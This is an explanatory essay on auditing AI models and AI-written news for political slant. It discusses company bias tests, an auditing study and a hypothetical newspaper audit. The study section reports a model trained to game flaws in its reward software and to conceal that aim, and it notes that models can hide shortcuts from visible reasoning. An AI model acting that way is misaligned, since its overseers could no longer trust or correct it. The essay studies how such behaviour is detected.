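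Other graders gave broadly similar results. GPT-5 agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. However, two models can agree because they both miss the same problems, and some of their disagreements were about what even-handed means. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed because one answer was clearly less persuasive than the other or merely stated that the issue was complex.

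A model could treat both sides equally in every pair of test prompts and still write slanted news. For example, it could mention the wells when asked for the case against the quarry but omit them from a summary of the hearing, which is closer to what newspapers need. Equal treatment can also be the wrong standard when the evidence favours one side.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published a month earlier, comes closer to addressing the problem of omission. Its test asks roughly 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from charged liberal to charged conservative. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias. One of these, covering one side more fully than another, was among the three most common. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and all the models showed more bias on emotionally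 charged questions, especially liberal ones.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show any political bias. That percentage is of all answers, including those about recipes and computer code. If one answer in a hundred concerned politics, the rate among political answers could be as high as 1%. The test also leaves out web search and the choice of sources, which is where the assistants in the Latvian election study went wrong.

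Each company chose its test's questions, definition of bias and settings, and used its own model as the grader. Both also had something to gain from a good result. Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic published its test as the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI". The results may still be true, and Claude did rate two rivals slightly above itself. But a company can choose not to publish a bad result. Suppose a company would publish a good result nine times in ten if its model were fair, and six times in ten if it were slanted. A reader who had thought the two equally likely should then be only 60% sure that the model is fair after seeing a good result (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)). If an independent tester would pass a fair model just as often but a slanted one only one time in ten, a good result should make the reader 90% sure.

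Anthropic released its questions and its instructions to the grader, so outsiders can repeat the test with other settings. But a developer can train a model to do well on published questions, so an independent tester should keep some of its own questions secret. It should also include ordinary news tasks, such as summarising a hearing.

### Searching a model for a hidden aim

Such tests look only at what a model writes. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues studied whether investigators could discover what a model was trying to achieve. They trained a model on documents about flaws in the software that scores answers during training, such as supposedly giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these flaws and trained it not to admit what it was doing. The model also exploited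 flaws it had encountered only in the documents, so it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from the software.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what its aim was or where it came from. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data all found the aim. They searched the training documents, questioned the model in ways that bypassed its secrecy, and used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read the answers, as a customer would, and did not find the aim.

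Four teams are too few to show how often such searches succeed. The task may also have been easier than finding a political aim, because the planted aim affected answers on many subjects and the training documents described the flaws outright. Still, a newspaper that rents a model has no more access than the team that failed, and its readers have less. Anyone who wants such a search must rely on the AI company to do it or to give investigators access.

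Some models reason in writing before they answer, and that reasoning can also be checked for slant. But if training penalises a model for shortcuts that are visible in its reasoning, the model can learn to stop mentioning them but still take them. A company that penalised visible signs of slant might likewise end up with slant that is harder to see.

### Comparing newspapers and rating articles

Even without access to a model, readers can protect themselves by reading newspapers that draft with different ones. Suppose three models each leave the wells out of 30% of their reports. If their omissions are independent, someone who reads all three reports will miss the wells only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If all three leave the wells out for the same reason, such as a shared tendency to write short summaries, the figure could be as high as 30%. Models from different companies tend to have similar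 biases, so a second kind of source, such as the minutes of the hearing or the residents' own newsletter, is more useful than a second model.

Few people have time for this, but a university or press council could do it for them by running a continuous audit. Each week, it would collect articles from many newspapers, as AI News Audit already does to measure AI use, and record which facts, sources and objections each article includes. Researchers could then compare coverage from before and after a change of owner or model, and they would have the hundreds of articles needed to detect a modest slant. The audit could miss a single decisive article, and readers would have to trust whoever decides which facts are important.

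Software could instead rate each article as people read it. In March 2025 the Los Angeles Times introduced Insights, an AI tool that places opinion pieces on the political spectrum and summarises opposing views. According to UTS (2025), an Australian university, Gustavo Arellano argued in a column that the city of Anaheim should not forget the Ku Klux Klan's role in its history, and Insights added a note that seemed to play down the Klan. The note was itself slanted by what it left out. MediaPost's *'LA Times' Pulls 'Insights' Bias Analysis From An Article On The KKK* reports that it described the Klan as a product of "white Protestant culture" without going into its racism, and that the newspaper removed Insights from the article.

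Nieman Lab's *Articles tagged Los Angeles Times* calls the attempt to look objective by adding an AI-written second side "kind of a mess". Benton (2025), in *There's another reason the L.A. Times' AI-generated opinion ratings are bad*, objects that the ratings make opinion pieces less persuasive by making it harder for readers to change their minds. A conservative who sees that a column leans left may stop reading before reaching an argument that would have been convincing. The tool is also poorly placed to reveal hidden slant, because it rates columns, which readers already know are opinion, and not news reports.

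The newspaper's owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, announced the tool, so readers who distrust him have little reason to trust its ratings. AllSides, which rates the political leaning of news organisations, called Insights a step in the right direction but listed its faults. It also disclosed that it had worked with the newspaper in the preceding months. Soon-Shiong had also wanted a separate "bias meter", but the newspaper never launched it and had "moved on", according to TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter*.

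Someone outside the newspaper should therefore audit a tool like this before readers rely on it. The auditor could take 200 thorough news reports, delete an important fact from half of them and see whether the tool flags those more often. The auditor could also swap the names of the two sides in a dispute, such as "Republican" and "Democrat", and leave the rest of the text unchanged. If the rating changes, the tool is slanted. Neither the toolmaker nor the newspaper should choose the reports, and the auditor would have to repeat the audit whenever the model behind the tool changes.

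### A regional chain and its owner

Suppose a company owns 20 local newspapers. In January its owner also buys a gravel firm that wants to dig quarries near several of the towns, and in June the newspapers start using an AI model to draft reports. A year later, campaigners complain that the papers play down the risk to wells. Owners have used newspapers to advance their outside interests before. Nieman Lab describes how Rupert Murdoch did this with his news outlets, which taught many Americans that an owner's finances can taint coverage.

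An auditor could begin by counting how many reports about the firm's quarries mention the wells, both in the chain's newspapers and in others that cover the same disputes. The figures here are invented.

| Reports that mention the wells | Before the purchase | After it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chain's newspapers | 60% | 40% | −20 points |
| Other newspapers | 62% | 58% | −4 points |

The other newspapers show how much of the fall was due to events, such as a wet year in which wells were less of a concern. The chain's share fell 16 points more than theirs. With 400 reports behind each percentage, chance would produce a gap that large about once in a thousand times, or somewhat more often because reports in the same newspaper resemble one another.

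The count shows a change but not its cause. If mentions of the wells dropped in January, the model can't have started the decline. If they dropped in June, both at the chain and at unrelated newspapers that adopted the same model, the owner probably didn't start it. The auditor should also check coverage of quarries that belong to the gravel firm's competitors. If the chain's reports still mention the wells there, the slant serves the owner's financial interests. If they omit those wells too, a general habit of leaving wells out is more likely.

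If the chain cooperates, the auditor could then rerun the drafting tool on the original source material, changing one thing at a time. Each version needs many runs because the model's word choice is partly random.

| Change or comparison | Likely cause if the wells reappear |
|---|---|
| Remove the chain's instructions | The instructions |
| Replace the gravel firm's name with an invented one | How the model treats that firm |
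| Add the hydrologist's report to the press release | One-sided source material |
| Read the model's first draft instead of the printed article | A person's cut |

The auditor would need records to establish who was responsible. The most useful are the dated history of the tool's instructions, the saved drafts, the messages between the owner and the editors, and the gravel firm's advertising contracts and payments to contributors. An ownership database would show only the purchase. If the chain refused to hand over the records, the auditor would need a court or an insider to get them. A message from the owner in January, followed by a new instruction to stress jobs, would establish that the owner was responsible.

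There may be no such message, because editors can guess what an owner wants without being told. The auditor can still give the editors the figures and count again six months later. If the editors keep the slant once they know about it, the coverage serves the owner, whatever first caused it. If the reports mention the wells again, the omission may have been an oversight, or the editors may have changed the coverage because they know someone is counting. The auditor should therefore also count something the editors haven't been told about, such as how often the reports mention lorries passing the school.
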